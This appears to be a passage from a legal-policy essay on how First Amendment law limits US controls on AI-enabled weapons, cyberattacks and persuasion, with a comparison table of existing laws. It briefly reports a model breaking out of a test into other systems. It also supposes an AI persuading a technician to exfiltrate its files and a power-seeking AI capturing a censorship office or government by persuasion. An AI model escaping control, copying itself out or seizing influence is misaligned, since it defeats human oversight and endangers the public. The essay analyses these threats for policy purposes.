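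SB 53 omits persuasion largely because of its threshold, since political damage isn't measured in deaths. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its own framework for similar reasons. Free-speech law may also have discouraged legislators, because a requirement to report on harmful persuasion would resemble the California requirement to report on contested speech that X defeated. SB 53 also disregards information that people could find in much the same form without an AI model. Morland argued unsuccessfully that the information in his article was already available elsewhere, and OpenAI is now making the same argument about ChatGPT.

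In May 2023, hundreds of public figures signed a statement that AI might cause human extinction. In *Artificial Intelligence, Existential Risk, and the First Amendment*, Kogan (2025) argues that this fear gives regulators little basis to act, because the output of advanced AI systems is protected speech in many important cases and the systems are unlikely to pose enough risk to override that protection. In Kogan's view, the First Amendment would benefit the country by blocking rules aimed at speculative dangers.

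The objection doesn't apply to controls on conduct and goods, because Congress can punish a break-in or require a laboratory to register without proving that humanity is in danger. It does apply to limits on output, though its strength varies. The danger from hacking is no longer speculative, because a model has broken out of a test and into other companies' systems. On nuclear weapons, Judge Warren accepted a prediction from two cabinet secretaries and a physicist who knew the subject. Nobody can yet offer comparable evidence that an AI is likely to gain power by persuading people. Persuasion experiments measure changes of opinion, which a court won't treat as an injury. Kogan's argument is therefore most convincing about persuasion, though documented campaigns by uncontrolled systems would weaken it there too.

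### The three routes compared

The table sets the main American controls side by side. "Review" means the First Amendment test that a court applies or would probably apply.

| Route | Point controlled | Type of law | Review | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Listed pathogens | Registration and background checks | Rational basis | In force |
| Weapons | DNA orders | Screening as a condition of federal research money | Rational basis | Under revision since May 2025 |
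| Weapons | Instructions | Ban on teaching bomb-making for a crime; suits for aiding a crime | A narrow exception for crime, and strict scrutiny outside it | In force, but prosecutors seldom use the ban |
| Cyberattacks | Entry into a computer | Criminal ban | Rational basis | In force |
| Cyberattacks | Advanced chips | Export licenses | Rational basis | In force, with frequent changes |
| Cyberattacks | Code that unlocks protected works | Ban on distributing the tool | Intermediate | In force |
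| Persuasion | Messages | Bans on election deepfakes | Strict | Judges ruled against California, Hawaii and Montana |
| Persuasion | Automated calls | Consent requirement | Intermediate | In force |
| Persuasion | Foreign control of an app | Forced sale | Intermediate | Upheld; new owners since January 2026 |
| Persuasion | Accounts without a responsible person | Duty on platforms to suspend them | Probably intermediate | Not enacted |
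| Persuasion | Human helpers | Registration of people who lobby on an AI's instructions | Probably intermediate | Not enacted |
| All three | A model's answers | Lawsuits and output rules | Unsettled | Before the courts |

The level of review depends on what a law regulates and hardly at all on whether the threat is persuasion, a cyberattack or a weapon. A law against a dangerous manual meets much the same resistance as a law against a deceptive video. Premise 2 leaves out the other things a persuasion campaign needs besides messages, such as accounts, phone lines, rented servers and often money and human helpers. Governments may regulate all of these for reasons unrelated to what the messages say. Premise 3 is right about the messages and mostly wrong about the rest. Congress hasn't passed the two most useful rules for the shutdown case, but no court has ruled them out.

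Premise 4 holds in a narrower form. Governments can't reliably control weapons knowledge or code, but they don't have to control the knowledge to defend against weapons, because an attacker who has it still needs the pathogen. When the secret of the hydrogen bomb got out, most countries still lacked the factories to build one. Persuasion has no such material stage. An argument needs nothing more once it reaches a reader, and the First Amendment fully protects a reader who repeats it.

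Cyberattacks fall between weapons and persuasion. Malicious code spreads as freely as an argument, and an AI may already have the computers it needs. The law lets defenders do almost anything to protect their own systems, but millions of separate owners must do this, and many are slow to fix known flaws. This arrangement isn't a chokepoint in the strict sense, which casts doubt on premise 1, because a defense can be fairly strong without one if the individual targets are hard to break. People are also separate targets with their own defenses, and free-speech law assumes that those defenses work.

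### The target's own judgment

In 1943 the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of Thelma Martin, a Jehovah's Witness who had handed out leaflets door to door in an Ohio town that banned the practice. The Court ruled that the town could not decide for householders whether to receive such visitors. Barthold cites this and other cases to show that American law expects people to hear ideas and judge for themselves which are true. Justice Jackson wrote in 1945 that every person must be "his own watchman for truth".

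Liability law rests on the same assumption. Tone cites a 1959 Pennsylvania case in which a coal operator taunted a visitor into jumping into a water-filled trench, where he drowned. The court held that the operator was not liable because an adult in possession of his faculties can decide whether to take a dare. Tone argues that a reader can weigh an idea and reject it, unlike a car buyer, who can't inspect every part of an accelerator.

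On this view, persuasion is hard to defend against for a principled reason. A virus or an attack on a power grid does harm without the victim's consent, but persuasion succeeds only through the target's own decision. A government that blocks a persuasive message therefore overrides the decision it claims to protect. Careful drafting couldn't close the exemption, because a law that stopped AI systems from convincing people of lawful opinions would defeat the purpose of the rule.

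This seems right as far as it goes, and it explains why the message-based laws keep losing in court. But it leaves room for other laws. A person can judge an argument well and still be fooled about who is making it, like the senator's aide whose 5,000 letters all came from one machine. A rule that removes invented voters gives the aide better evidence without substituting the government's judgment for the aide's.

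The dare and the mushroom book also involved people who harmed only themselves. If an AI persuades a technician to copy its files to an outside server, the technician's decision may harm strangers. When such a decision is a crime, the law can punish both the request and the copying because of the risk to others. That reasoning doesn't extend to votes, because voters impose their choices on everyone else in every election. Anyone who wants an exception for AI influence has to explain what makes a vote illegitimate when each voter heard the argument, knew its source and agreed with it. The persuader's skill is not a good answer, since nobody annuls an election because one side had the better speechwriter, but concealment and fraud are.

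Nothing in the persuasion experiments comes close to showing that AI persuades so skillfully that people's agreement no longer reflects their judgment. If later evidence did show this, the assumption that adults can look after themselves would need to change, and judges would have to draw the line between persuasion and manipulation that they have so far refused to draw.

### The chokepoint as a prize

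A second argument is that a government shouldn't want a strong persuasion chokepoint even if judges allowed one. Barthold recalls Arthur Koestler's novel *Darkness at Noon*, in which a Soviet library loses its books on politics and receives new histories and memoirs of the same dead leaders. He writes that an AI model under government control would be like that library, except that officials could rewrite it "quickly, silently, and at scale". He cites a 2025 poll in which 60% of Americans said they used AI to find information. He asks conservatives and liberals each to imagine the politicians they oppose in charge.

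An AI that sought power could use such a system in the same way. An office that decides which arguments reach the public could suppress warnings about the AI and let the AI's own case through. The AI might not need to hack anything if it could persuade the few officials who ran the office, or if the office had delegated its decisions to the AI. Because the defense would concentrate influence over the public in one office, the AI would not have to win people over one by one.

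Every chokepoint is worth seizing, but there is good reason to treat controls on speech differently. Whoever captures one can also hide the capture. If an AI captured the office that screens DNA orders, it could approve its own order, but it couldn't stop a newspaper from reporting what it had done. Errors in defenses against cyberattacks and weapons therefore tend to come to light, while an error in restricting speech may stay hidden. Because people have to learn that a law is bad before they repeal it, a mistaken restriction on speech is harder to reverse than Judge Warren supposed when he wrote that a bad law can always be repealed.

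The best reply is that a few companies already decide what billions of people see, and they would keep that power even if a government gave up its own controls. An AI could target a platform's ranking system instead of a ministry, and one unauthorized change to xAI's Grok has already altered what a chatbot told a large public. Weak government defenses are also risky, because an AI that gained control of a government by persuasion would have little reason to keep the First Amendment.

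But that reply supports only limiting who may own or secretly steer a large channel, auditing it from outside, and keeping several rivals in business. It doesn't support giving one more body the power to judge arguments. A rule that lets officials ask only whether a person is responsible for an account would be much less useful than that power to someone who seized it, because they couldn't openly use it to favor one side.

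A usurper could still benefit from such a rule, since a hostile government could use a register of the people behind anonymous accounts to decide whom to arrest. Platforms can reduce that danger by checking that an account has a person behind it and then deleting the proof. They would lose some ability to trace an operator later, which would make the rule weaker against an AI that has recruited real people to vouch for its accounts.
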